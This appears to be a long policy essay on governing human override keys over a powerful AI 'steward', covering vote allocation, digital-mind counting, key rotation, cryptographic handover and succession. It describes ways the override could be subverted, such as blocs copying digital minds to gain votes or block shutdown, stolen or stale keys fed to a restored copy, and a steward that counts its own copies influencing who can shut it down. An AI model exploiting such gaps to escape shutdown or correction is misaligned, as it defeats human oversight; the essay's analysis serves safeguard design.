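Companies already publish rules for their AI models and keep the power to amend those rules. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which developers and users cannot override (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

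OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few". Users have wide control over what a model does for them. But nobody outside OpenAI has a vote on the Spec, so one company holds the power that matters most over a century.

A new section in the October revision requires models to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. It says they should also report disagreements and any sign that someone has compromised their oversight. Mowshowitz quotes another passage that says a model may help people reflect but must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to instructions from OpenAI. A steward with this rule could tell the key holders that they would probably come to support a reallocation, but it would have to wait for their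 vote.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability and requires its models to accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closest to addressing a dispute over who holds the override power. Anthropic writes and revises the constitution, with some comments from Claude models, and its official decision-making processes have the final say over how Claude is trained and corrected. Under the constitution, if thieves steal the model or a group inside Anthropic tries to bypass those processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive, without resisting shutdown or retraining. This works when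 Claude can tell that the people instructing it are outside the official process, but the constitution gives no procedure for choosing between two boards that each claim to run that process.

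## Should shares be fixed or follow population?

Founders could reduce the need for amendments by setting each holder's votes with a formula, such as one based on population. The shares would then change without a new negotiation each time.

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought recommends against tying votes to population. After AGI, a country could quickly add people by creating digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If each person had one vote, "whichever country grew its population the fastest could seize power". Forethought also rejects one vote per country, because people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. It prefers weights fixed at the start, like the founders' equity in MacAskill's draft treaty.

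Forethought concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. It cites this as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary, which postpones the choice between fixed and changing shares.

### Three blocs over fifty years

Suppose three blocs of states each start with 100 million people and a third of the votes. One shrinks by 1% a year, one stays the same size, and one grows by 2% a year, a rate many African countries have exceeded for decades.

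| After 50 years | Shrinking bloc | Stable bloc | Growing bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 61 million | 100 million | 269 million |
| Votes if shares are fixed | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Votes if shares follow population | 14.1% | 23.3% | 62.6% |

With fixed shares, a citizen of the shrinking bloc ends up with 4.4 times as much say as a citizen of the growing one. The shrinking and stable blocs together can pass anything that needs two-thirds of the votes, although they contain only 37% of the people.

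If votes follow population, the growing bloc gets a majority in the 29th year and two-thirds in the 58th. Many people would call that fair, since most of the population would live there by then, and the other blocs would have decades to prepare.

Digital minds could shorten those decades to a few years. Suppose each bloc's human population stays at 100 million, but one bloc creates a million digital minds and then doubles their number every year. If each digital mind counts as a person, that bloc has a majority of the votes in the seventh year and two-thirds in the ninth.

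The other blocs could create digital minds too. If every bloc made as many as its hardware could run, votes would depend on computing power, even if the treaty allocated them by population. A bloc could fit more minds on its hardware by running each one very slowly, or start millions of minds just before a census and switch them off afterwards. It could also design minds that always agreed with its government.

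Fixed shares would prevent this takeover, but they could be unjust. By the tenth year, the bloc that creates digital minds would contain 85% of all minds, human and digital, but still have a third of the votes. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the digital minds have interests of their own that deserve a say, which the founders probably won't know when they write the allocation.

### How migration changed who can amend the US Constitution

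Fixed shares can also shift power when people move. Suber (1987), in *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, imagines three-quarters of Americans moving to California. Because ratification depends on the number of states, the other 49 could then amend the US Constitution against the wishes of every Californian, or block any amendment that all Californians wanted.

Suber checked how close the country had come to this by ranking the states by population at each census from 1790 to 1980. The least populous three-quarters of the states, which together can ratify an amendment, first contained less than half of the population in 1820, when their share was 49.6%. By 1970 it was 39.8%. The least populous group of states able to block an amendment contained 13.3% of the population in 1790 and 4.3% in 1980.

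People moved to a few large states, and the country admitted new states of very different sizes, which produced this result without any change to the ratification rule. The trend has since stalled, and the two figures were still about 40% and 4.4% at the 2020 census.

Suber found that Black and Hispanic Americans, union members and people in poverty were concentrated in the most populous states, so migration had reduced their influence more than other people's.

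The small states have never used this power to its limit. The closest case is Prohibition in 1919, when the first 36 states to ratify contained 62.5% of the population. The average share for all amendments after the Bill of Rights is about 80%. The House of Representatives is another safeguard, since its seats follow population and amendments normally need its approval. The states can avoid the House only by calling a convention, which they have never done.

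American states also rarely split into large against small, because small states disagree with each other about most subjects. A vote on whether to allocate override keys by population would be different, since every holder could calculate beforehand whether it would gain or lose.

Suber's preferred remedy is a national referendum. It could require 75% support nationwide and 51% in each of three-quarters of the states, to stop a few large states from dominating. But the states would have to ratify the switch to a referendum under the existing rule. In 1869, Senator Garrett Davis tried to avoid that problem by proposing ratification by referendum and asking that voters ratify his proposal the same way.

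### House seats and the missing update of 1920

Congress has redistributed the seats in the House of Representatives after every census except the one in 1920. The Constitution requires a census every ten years, but for a long time Congress had to pass a new law after each one to assign the seats. Congress usually made the House larger, so few states lost seats.

The 1920 census was the first to find that most Americans lived in towns and cities. Many House members thought the chamber was too big to grow, but keeping it at 435 seats would have taken seats from 11 states. Rural members also disputed the count because the government had taken it in January, when many farm workers were away. Congress argued for the rest of the decade without reallocating seats. In 1930, California still had 11 seats, though its population entitled it to 20.

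In 1929, before the next census, Congress passed a law requiring the president to report each state's new population and the number of seats it should get. Those numbers would now take effect unless Congress passed a different law.

Twenty-seven House seats moved between states after the 1930 census. The states that lost seats had 210 of the 435 members, while the states that gained had 151. If the House had needed to approve the change, the losing states would have needed eight more votes to reject it. Under the 1929 law, they would have had to get a new law through both chambers and past the president to stop it.

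As a concession to rural politicians, the 1929 law left out an earlier requirement that a state's districts have roughly equal populations. State legislatures with rural majorities could therefore keep drawing small rural districts and large urban ones, and many did until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1964.

Control of the formula still mattered after updates became automatic. Seats come in whole numbers, so the formula needs a rounding rule. In 1941, a Democratic Congress changed the rule, which moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas, where Democrats were almost certain to win it.

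The most serious abuse was the counting of enslaved people. Until the Civil War, the Constitution counted three-fifths of them toward a state's House seats, although they could not vote. This gave enslavers more power. After the 1790 census, Virginia had 19 seats, but would have had 13 based on its free population alone. An allocation of override keys could repeat this abuse if it counted digital minds but let the government or company that ran them control the votes.

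### IMF quotas: an update that needs 85%

Votes can be based on something other than population. Intelsat based them on each member's use of its satellites. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend mostly on each member's quota, the amount it pays in, which broadly reflects the size of its economy.

The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, but it does not have to change them. A change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), so it can block any change on its own.

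The IMF's sixteenth quota review ended in December 2023 with a 50% increase in every member's quota, which left each member's share unchanged. *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (IMF, 2023) attributes the unchanged shares to disagreement over the quota formula and how to realign shares. Governors with 92.86% of the votes supported the increase.

Even an increase that took votes from nobody was slow to take effect. Members with 85% of quotas also had to consent to their own increases, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that 132 members with 72.78% had done so by October 29, 2025. The US Congress had not authorized the American increase, and the other members could not reach 85% without it. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the IMF's managing director was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year. In May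 the IMF extended the deadline for consent again.

IMF members last agreed to redistribute shares in 2010, and the new shares took effect in 2016. The United States kept about 16.5%, enough to retain its veto, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. In 1978, members had already raised the majority needed to amend the IMF's founding treaty from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto when the US share later fell below 20%.

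Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, in *A Challenging Imperative*, calculate what would happen if all quotas strictly followed the current formula. The US share of votes would fall to 13.99%, ending its veto, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. They consider the cut to the US share a "non-starter" in negotiations.

However, the IMF usually applies the formula only to newly created quotas, so the change is gradual. The next table assumes that each review raises total quotas by 50% and distributes all the new quotas by the formula, and that the economies' relative sizes stay the same.

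| Reviews completed | US share of votes | China's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 11.5% |

The United States would lose its veto only at the third review, ten years after the first if reviews came every five years. A US government that thought only about the next review could accept the first two. One that looked further ahead might refuse even the first, for the same reason a founder might refuse to admit new members.

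Members also disagree about what the formula should measure. In 2013, developing countries produced nearly 32% of world income at market exchange rates, but 58% after adjusting for what money buys in each country, according to World Bank figures quoted by Vestergaard and Wade (2025) in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*. The IMF's formula relies on market rates. Colodenco and colleagues add that applying the formula strictly would reduce the shares of the poorest countries, so some of the members who most want a new distribution would lose from it.

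The World Bank has had similar trouble. Vestergaard and Wade recount that its members agreed in 2010 to review shareholdings every five years and to work toward a "dynamic formula". But they did not agree on a formula for the next review, and a review could end without any change. When the bank raises new capital, any shareholder can veto a reduction in its own relative share. In 2025 Argentina still had more shares than Indonesia, although its economy was little more than a third as large.

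China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, while its votes in these institutions hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes China's dissatisfaction as one motive for creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where China has 26.4% of the votes. For a dissatisfied key holder, the equivalent would be creating a rival steward, which would be more dangerous than a rival bank.

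### Lebanon's last census

Lebanon never repeated its 1932 census, so nobody had to vote against updating the shares. The census, taken under French rule, found a narrow Christian majority. Even then, critics disputed whom it included, because it counted many emigrants, most of whom were Christian.

When Lebanon became independent in 1943, Christian and Muslim leaders agreed informally that the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians would get six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims.

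By the 1970s Muslims were almost certainly the majority. Christian leaders had good reason to oppose a new census, and Lebanon has not held one since 1932. Muslim demands for a larger share of power contributed to the civil war that began in 1975, as did Palestinian armed groups based in the country and intervention by its neighbors. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the war, divided the seats in parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet.

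The equal division is also fixed. Most estimates now put Christians at around a third of Lebanese citizens, so they again have more seats than their share of the population would give them. Many Lebanese politicians still prefer not to hold a census. Equal shares assure Christians that they will not lose power as their numbers fall, and a census could reopen the dispute that the agreement settled.

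### When does an update go through?

An update to the shares that needs two-thirds of the votes fails if those whose shares would shrink hold more than one-third and vote together against it. If the update instead takes effect automatically and can only be stopped by a two-thirds vote, they need about twice as many votes to block it.

Even the automatic rule would not be enough in the three-bloc example, because the shrinking and stable blocs both lose from an update and together hold exactly two-thirds of the votes, which is enough to stop it. The founders would have to set a higher threshold for stopping an update, perhaps three-quarters. They would also have to set the same threshold for repealing the formula, or the two blocs could repeal it instead.

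| Allocation | Who decides whether to count? | Who controls the formula? | If nobody agrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 1790–1928 | The Constitution requires it | Congress, after each census | Old shares stay | Updated 13 times, then failed |
| US House since 1929 | The Constitution requires it | Congress, by standing law | New shares apply | Updated every decade |
| IMF | Economic data appear every year | Members, who dispute it | Old shares stay | Last redistribution agreed in 2010 |
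| Lebanon | The government | Party leaders | Old shares stay | Changed after a civil war |

The House managed 13 updates under the old procedure partly because it could add seats, so few states lost any. With override keys, adding votes would not prevent losses in the same way, because the holders' shares of power would still total 100%.

We cannot isolate the effect of the default from so few cases. Americans in a state that loses a seat still belong to the same country as those in the states that gain one, and they can move to a growing state, so they have less to fear than a government that loses control over a steward. But the 1929 change is a fairly good comparison, because the country, the legislature and the census stayed the same while the default changed.

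A default also works only if the formula gives a definite answer. If the IMF had an automatic rule but no agreed formula, its members would argue about what the rule required. Founders would need to settle beforehand who is counted, who does the counting, which date applies and how to round the results. They might agree more easily before they know which of them will gain, though they could already guess a good deal from population forecasts.

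A steward could apply a population formula without waiting for a legislature, and no holder could simply ignore the result. But the steward probably should not count the population. If digital minds had votes, a steward that counted those minds would help decide who could shut it down, and some of them might be its own copies.

### Caps, minimum shares and copied minds

A cap on how much each bloc's share of votes can change in a year would let votes follow ordinary population growth while slowing a takeover by copying digital minds. In the three-bloc example, no bloc's share of the human population changes by more than about 0.6 percentage points a year. A cap of 0.7 points would not affect those changes, but it would delay the bloc that doubles its digital minds from reaching a majority until about the 25th year, instead of the seventh.

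The IMF (2026) endorsed the general idea in April 2026, when it published principles under which no single review should change a member's share excessively in either direction. However, a cap only postpones the takeover, and it also slows justified changes. If half of a bloc's people fled to a neighbor after a disaster, shifting the votes to match might take decades.

Minimum shares protect small or shrinking states. The IMF's principles include protecting the quota shares of its poorest members, and the World Bank gave each member 250 basic votes in addition to the votes that came with its shares. But the bank kept the number at 250 as it created new shares. According to Vestergaard and Wade, basic votes therefore fell from more than 10% of the total to 2.8%, before a reform that began in 2008 partly reversed the decline.

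Founders could avoid this by setting the minimum as a percentage of all votes. States could still exploit the minimum by splitting. If every state had at least 0.2% of the votes, a small state could split into ten states that together had 2%. The treaty could require the successors to share one minimum, but it would then treat them worse than other states of the same size.

Digital minds need a counting rule of their own, and each obvious candidate has a serious drawback.

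| Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Count only biological humans | Excludes digital minds that may deserve a say, and does not stop rapid growth from artificial wombs |
| Count all copies of one mind as one person | A bloc can make each copy slightly different |
| Count a mind only after it has run for 20 years | Moves the majority in the example from year 7 to year 27, and makes minds with a fair claim wait too |
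| Divide the original's vote among its copies | After ten doublings, each copy has 1/1,024 of a vote |

Dividing one vote among a person's copies is the most reliable defense, because copying then never adds to a bloc's total. But in effect this also stops the bloc's share from growing with its digital population, so if the copies develop into different people with different interests, they face the same unfairness as under fixed shares. Counting copies as one person has a related problem, because someone must decide when two copies have become different enough to count separately, and the bloc that made them would want a test that is easy to pass.

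Under a double requirement like Suber's, decisions would need both a majority of the fixed shares and a majority of votes weighted by population. In the digital example, the bloc that multiplies would soon control the population vote, but it would hold only a third of the fixed shares, so it could not act without another bloc.

It could still refuse, so it would gain a veto. This is a serious flaw in an override, because a single bloc could keep a dangerous steward running by making enough copies. Founders could reduce the risk by letting a majority of the fixed shares order a temporary pause, and by applying the double requirement only to retraining the steward, dissolving it or changing the allocation. The other two blocs could then still pause the steward, however many minds the third had created.

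## How does rotation of key holders work, and what does it prevent?

Rotation limits how long anyone holds a key. A formula can change how many votes a seat carries and still leave the same person in it for forty years. People use "rotation" for three different changes, and each can happen without the others.

| What changes | Example | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the seat | A state replaces the minister who signs for it | One person's hold on a key | Which states have seats, and who picks the person |
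| The state or group that has the seat | Another state wins Japan's elected seat on the UN Security Council | One state's hold on a key | Any permanent seats, the threshold, and the rule for moving seats |
| The cryptographic key | The same holders receive new signing devices | The usefulness of stolen keys | Every seat and every holder |

If nine founding states each had to send a new official every five years to hold their key, no official could become indispensable, and a spy agency that had bribed one would have to start again with the replacement. But the rule would not give a tenth state a key. The permanent members of the Security Council have replaced their ambassadors many times since 1945, and two of their seats have passed to successor states, but there are still five vetoes.

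### How a steward could recognize new keys

With digital signatures, each holder has a private key that produces signatures and a public key that lets anyone check them. The steward would store a list of the holders' public keys. An attacker who could change that list would control the override without stealing any holder's private key.

Software companies have a similar problem. A computer must know whose signatures make an update genuine, even after the signers change. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for handling this. Suppose there are nine holders, six must sign, and three are due to leave. Under TUF's procedure, the handover would go like this:

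1. The holders draft a new list with an expiry date and a version number one higher than the last.
2. At least six holders on the old list sign it.
3. At least six holders on the new list sign it.
4. The steward checks the version number and both sets of signatures, stores the new list, and stops accepting keys that are no longer on it.

The old holders' signatures authorize the change, and the new holders' signatures show that enough of them have working keys. The two lists can require different numbers of signatures. In TUF's example, the change needs signatures from at least two holders on the old list and three on the new one.

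A holder who is on both lists can count toward both thresholds. In the example with nine holders, the six who are staying could therefore complete the handover alone, and the newcomers would never have to prove that their keys work. Founders could fix this by requiring every newcomer to sign.

It also means that the three who are leaving cannot block their own removal. That is useful if their terms have ended, but six holders could use the same procedure to expel three opponents at any time and replace them with allies. And if four of the nine refuse to sign, the old list stays in force, even if a rotation is due. The signatures prove only that enough of the old holders approved the new list. The steward would have to check separately that the change followed the schedule or the result of an election.

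A computer that has been offline for years may still trust an old list of key holders. TUF requires it to download every later version in order and check each against the one before. This would matter for a steward that its operators sometimes restore from a saved copy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for keeping an AI's goals stable. A copy saved twenty years ago would recognize the key holders of that time. Six of them, or a thief with their keys, could give it a false successor list before it received the real one.

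An attacker could also keep the new list from reaching the steward. TUF limits this attack with the expiry date, because a computer stops updating if the newest list it can find has expired. If a steward copied this rule and stopped recognizing the keys on an expired list, nobody could override it, but if it kept recognizing them, the attacker would have kept the former holders in power. The steward might have to pause most of its work until a valid list arrived.

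Rotation doesn't help if thieves obtain enough of the current keys to meet the threshold, since they can then sign a new list of keys themselves. In that case, TUF's specification calls for replacing the keys through some other channel and warns that a safe recovery is nearly impossible.

Regular handovers help holders find problems early. Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, has five root key holders, three of whom must normally sign. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) set out a plan for the holders to meet every four months and publish an updated list, partly to detect lost devices and partly to bring in new people. A participant in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, an online discussion of such keys, says many keys have later turned out to be weak or exposed. That is a reason to stop trusting old keys even if every former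 holder is honest.

### Replacing the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010, computers have been able to check that these translations are genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that starts from one root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, stores that key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States.

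ICANN has replaced the root key twice, in 2018 and on October 11, 2026. The second date comes from *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and *Root KSK Ceremonies*, both by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, and from *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice by Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 26, 2024 | ICANN generates the new key |
| January 11, 2025 | ICANN publishes it alongside the old one |
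| February 10, 2025 | Computers that have seen the new key for 30 days begin to trust it |
| October 11, 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| January 11, 2027 | ICANN is due to revoke the old key |
| April 29, 2027 | ICANN is due to delete the old key |

The old key signs the new one, as in TUF, but computers also wait 30 days before trusting it. If a thief used a stolen root key to add his own key, ICANN would have those 30 days to notice and respond. According to JPRS, ICANN announced on October 15 that the switch had gone as planned and it was assessing reports of some affected systems.

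Earlier attempts went less smoothly. ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year because computers were sending contradictory reports about which keys they trusted (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). The plan was then to replace the key every three years, but preparations stalled in 2020 and 2021 because the people who attend the key ceremonies could not travel, according to slides presented to NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that protected it. The planned three-year interval became eight years, even though nobody opposed replacing the key.

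Destroying an old key protects even the computers that never learn it was replaced. Wessels and Arends, who work for two of the organizations that run the root, found that about 3.5% of a sample of DNS servers still trusted the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. IANA's log records that the key was deleted at two ceremonies that year.

Key holders are replaced separately from the key. Outside volunteers fill 21 seats. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, who attend ceremonies and help activate the hardware, and seven are recovery key share holders, whose smart cards can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lets IANA retire an officer who has served more than five years. To limit disruption, IANA retires at most one officer for length of service at each regular ceremony, usually the longest-serving. Recovery key share holders have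 no term limit.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that only one of the 14 officers has served since 2010, compared with three of the seven recovery share holders. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because officers also have to travel to ceremonies and may tire of the job sooner.

Employees of ICANN and of Verisign, the company that helps manage the root, cannot serve as key holders. However, IANA selects the volunteers from the applications it receives, so rotation has replaced most of the key holders without changing who chooses them. An override body with this arrangement could replace its members every five years while the same organization kept choosing them indefinitely.

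### How to pass on a split secret

MacAskill's plan to split a decryption key among nine founders creates a harder problem, because the pieces work for whoever has them.

A smaller example of the same technique, using a straight line instead of the curve, shows how to change the shares without changing the secret. Suppose the secret is 10 and any two of three holders can recover it. The shares are points on the line 10 + 3*x*, so holders 1, 2 and 3 have 13, 16 and 19. Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 13 − 16 = 10. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

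To refresh the shares, the holders add points from a random line that passes through zero, here 5*x*.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Amount added | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| New share | 18 | 26 | 34 |

The new shares still give 2 × 18 − 26 = 10. But a thief who stole holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's share after it would get 2 × 13 − 26 = 0 instead of 10.

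The holders can also pass the secret to three new people, A, B and C, without anyone putting it together on the way:

1. Starting from the old shares, holder 1 doubles 13 to get 26, and holder 2 turns 16 into −16. These two numbers add up to the secret.
2. Holder 1 hides 26 in a new line, 26 + 4*x*, and sends 30 to A, 34 to B and 38 to C.
3. Holder 2 hides −16 in another line, −16 + *x*, and sends −15 to A, −14 to B and −13 to C.
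4. Each newcomer adds up what he or she received. A has 15, B has 20 and C has 25.

Any two newcomers can now recover the secret. A and B, for example, compute 2 × 15 − 20 = 10. *Pivot* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a general version in which the new group can have a different threshold and each old holder must prove that it split its real share. Without that proof, one dishonest holder could send wrong numbers and leave the newcomers with shares of a useless secret.

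The old shares, 13 and 16, still give 10 after the handover. Sharma and Srivastava therefore assume in their security argument that honest holders erase their old shares. In a report for Obol, a project that splits keys among several operators, aragirtas describes a case in which old shares were kept. A group of six operators now requires four shares to rebuild the key, but two former operators and one current operator can still rebuild it with their shares from an earlier period, when three were enough.

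The handover is another weak point, since an attacker may be able to corrupt members of the old and new groups at once. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes groups of five in which any three shares reveal the secret. An attacker who controls two members of each group has too few shares from either group to reveal the secret, but could collect three different shares during a simple handover. The CHURP system prevents this by temporarily raising the number of shares needed from three to five.

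Nobody can prove that every copy of a share has been destroyed. A holder who smashes a device in front of witnesses might have copied its contents first. The safest response is to replace the secret itself. For the model weights in MacAskill's plan, this would mean encrypting them again with a new key and destroying every copy encrypted with the old key, because six former holders could still open an old copy. Signing keys are much easier to rotate, since the steward can stop accepting a former holder's signature. Founders who expect to change the holders often would do better to use signatures for override votes and keep split secrets for things they must encrypt.

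### Seats that take turns

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, rotates votes among people who all keep their seats. Its Governing Council consists of six executive board members and the governors of the national central banks. Since Bulgaria adopted the euro on January 1, 2026, 21 governors have shared 15 votes. These votes rotate every month, and governors without a vote still attend and speak.

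| Group | Members | Votes | Share of the time each member can vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive board | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Governors from the five highest-ranked countries | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Other governors | 16 | 11 | 69% |

The ranking depends mainly on the size of each country's economy and partly on its financial sector. Under the existing rules, if a 22nd country joins, the governors will divide into three groups of five, 11 and six, with four, eight and three votes respectively. Governors in the lowest group would then vote half the time, and nobody would need to negotiate a new allocation.

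This rotation keeps the number of votes at 21 as the euro area grows, but it gives a larger share of them to the executive board, whose members do not rotate. The board has 29% of the votes and would have 22% if every governor voted at every meeting.

A monthly rotation schedule would suit an override less well than it suits interest-rate decisions, because a faction that wanted to dissolve or protect the steward could look up the month in which its opponents had the fewest votes and wait until then to act.

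On the UN Security Council, states take turns holding the ten elected seats, five of which change hands each year. If the 188 states without a permanent seat took strict turns, each would serve for two years in every 37 or 38. In practice they compete for votes, and Japan has served twelve terms while more than 50 members have never served. The ban on consecutive terms stops an elected member from holding its seat for more than two years at a time, but it does not ensure that every state gets a turn.

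### Staggered terms and a nine-of-twelve threshold

Terms are staggered when only some of the seats, such as half, change at a time. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, staggers the terms of the 12 people on its Security Council, who hold an override. Any nine of them can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Under the rules Arbitrum adopted in 2023, people who own its tokens elect six members every six months, and each serves for a year.

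Software installs the winners, so the outgoing members don't have to sign anything. But nine members could use their emergency power to rewrite that software and stay in office. Arbitrum's constitution forbids this use of the power, and users could leave the network if it happened. People who depended on a steward for food and electricity would find it much harder to leave.

Suppose an override body has 12 seats, needs nine keys to act and renews half its seats each term. A faction with no seats wins all six that are up for election. It can now block any decision, because the other six members cannot supply nine keys. Even four seats would have been enough to block. But the faction needs nine seats to act alone, so it must win at least three more in the next election.

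The table compares other ways of staggering the same body. The last two columns assume that in each election the faction has a one-in-three chance of winning all the available seats and otherwise wins none.

| Seats renewed at a time | Elections needed to block | Elections needed to control | Share of the time it can block | Share of the time it has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
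| 6 | 1 | 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 70% | 4% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 41% | 11% |

Renewing six seats at a time instead of all 12 cuts the share of time the faction is in control from a third to a ninth. But it raises the share of time the faction can block from a third to more than half, because winning either of the last two elections gives it enough seats. Renewing three at a time lets the faction block less often than renewing six does, because blocking takes four seats and the faction must win two elections to get them.

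These figures assume that each election is independent. If opinion favors the faction for several elections in a row, staggering only delays its takeover, and it also delays the recovery afterward. In the body that renews half its seats each term, a faction holding all 12 seats loses control after one defeat but can keep blocking until the next election.

The voting method also affects how easily a faction can take control. If each voter can back six candidates, a disciplined 51% can win all six seats. Arbitrum's voters instead divide their votes among the candidates, so any faction with more than two-sevenths of the votes (29%) can be sure of two of the six seats. After two elections it would have four of the 12 seats, enough to block action for as long as its support lasted. To be sure of the nine seats needed to act, a faction would need more than 71% of the votes in one election and 57%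 in the other. This protects minorities well against a takeover, but it also lets them stop an override.

Arbitrum's constitution aims to keep any one organization from holding more than three council seats, one fewer than it would need to block a decision. That rule is worth copying if someone can tell who belongs to which organization, though allied governments could coordinate their votes without any formal tie. If a temporary pause needed only six keys, the members outside a faction could still order one after that faction won every seat contested in a single election.

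### What rotation costs

New key holders know less than the people they replace. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 American states in 2002 and found that term limits had shifted power from legislative leaders to governors and the bureaucracy. Inexperienced key holders might similarly come to depend on the steward, which would know more about its own work than anyone else and would never rotate out. Overlapping terms help, and so does letting successors observe meetings before their terms begin, as new members of the UN Security Council do for three months.

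Rotation also produces former holders. Nine seats with five-year terms would have 108 occupants in sixty years, and 99 of them would have retired by the start of the last term. If each had held a piece of a secret that never changed, a thief could look for six careless people in any one of the 11 retired groups. Longer terms would mean fewer people to protect, but each would be a target for longer.

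A delay in installing new holders could disable the override altogether. If six of the 12 members leave before their successors have working keys, the remaining six cannot reach the required nine. ICANN got through the pandemic partly by signing ahead. Ceremonies in April 2020 and February 2021 each produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, according to IANA's log. Override holders could not do this, because anyone who stole a shutdown order signed in advance could use it.

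IANA also requires its representatives to serve until it has installed a replacement. An override body could adopt that rule, but it would give holders a reason to delay their own replacement. A reserve of approved successors would make such delays harder to justify. IANA has 12 backups for its 21 seats, and each backup must meet the same requirements as active representatives and be ready to fill a vacancy immediately.

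## How should keys pass from one generation to the next?

Rotation guarantees new keyholders, but they may think exactly as the old ones did. How likely that is depends largely on who chooses them. A seat can pass to a successor in at least four ways, or it can lapse.

| Method | Example | Likely resemblance to the last holder |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting holders choose | India's Supreme Court | Close |
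| An outside body appoints | US Supreme Court | Closer if holders can time their departure |
| Voters elect | US House of Representatives | Depends on the voters, and can change abruptly |
| The key comes with an office | US president's control of nuclear weapons | Depends on how the office is filled |
| The seat lapses | The founders' share at Anthropic | No successor |

### When holders choose their own successors

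People who choose their own colleagues tend to choose people like themselves. In *Who Shall Govern?*, Westphal and Zajac (1995) studied new directors at large American companies between 1986 and 1991. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive in background where the chief executive dominated the board, and to resemble the existing directors where the board was stronger.

Holders may also defend their right to choose their successors. Since 1993, India's most senior judges have in effect selected the new members of the country's higher courts. In 2014 Parliament passed a constitutional amendment to give the task to a commission that included the law minister and two outsiders. Nobody in either house voted against it. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down the next year by four votes to one, and the senior judges kept the power to select new members.

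But holders can misjudge the people they pick. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. Franco died in 1975, and within two years the new king had overseen free elections. John Paul II or Benedict XVI had appointed each of the 115 cardinals who elected a pope in 2013, yet the cardinals chose Francis, who was much less conservative than either.

Whether such mistakes add up depends on how the holders divide the choice of successors. Suppose seven key holders all trust the steward, and all seven retire at once. Each newcomer shares the view of whoever chose them with probability 0.9, and otherwise takes the opposite view. The table shows the chance that most of the seven holders still trust the steward after several handovers.

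| Handovers | Each holder names one successor | The majority names all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 62% | 97% |
| 20 | 51% | 95% |

If each key holder names one successor, a holder who was chosen by mistake and disagrees with the founders will probably name someone else who disagrees. After 20 handovers, the founders' view has almost no influence. If the majority of holders fills every seat instead, it replaces the dissenters at the next handover. The founders' view would then still have a 95% chance of prevailing after 20 handovers, which is two centuries with ten-year terms.

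### When someone else chooses

Appointment by an outside body weakens this effect, but holders can often influence the choice by timing their departure. US Supreme Court justices serve for life, and the president appoints their successors with the Senate's consent. Anthony Kennedy retired in 2018 under a Republican president, and Stephen Breyer in 2022 under a Democratic one. In each case the seat went to one of the justice's former law clerks. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, died in office in 2020, and a conservative took her seat.

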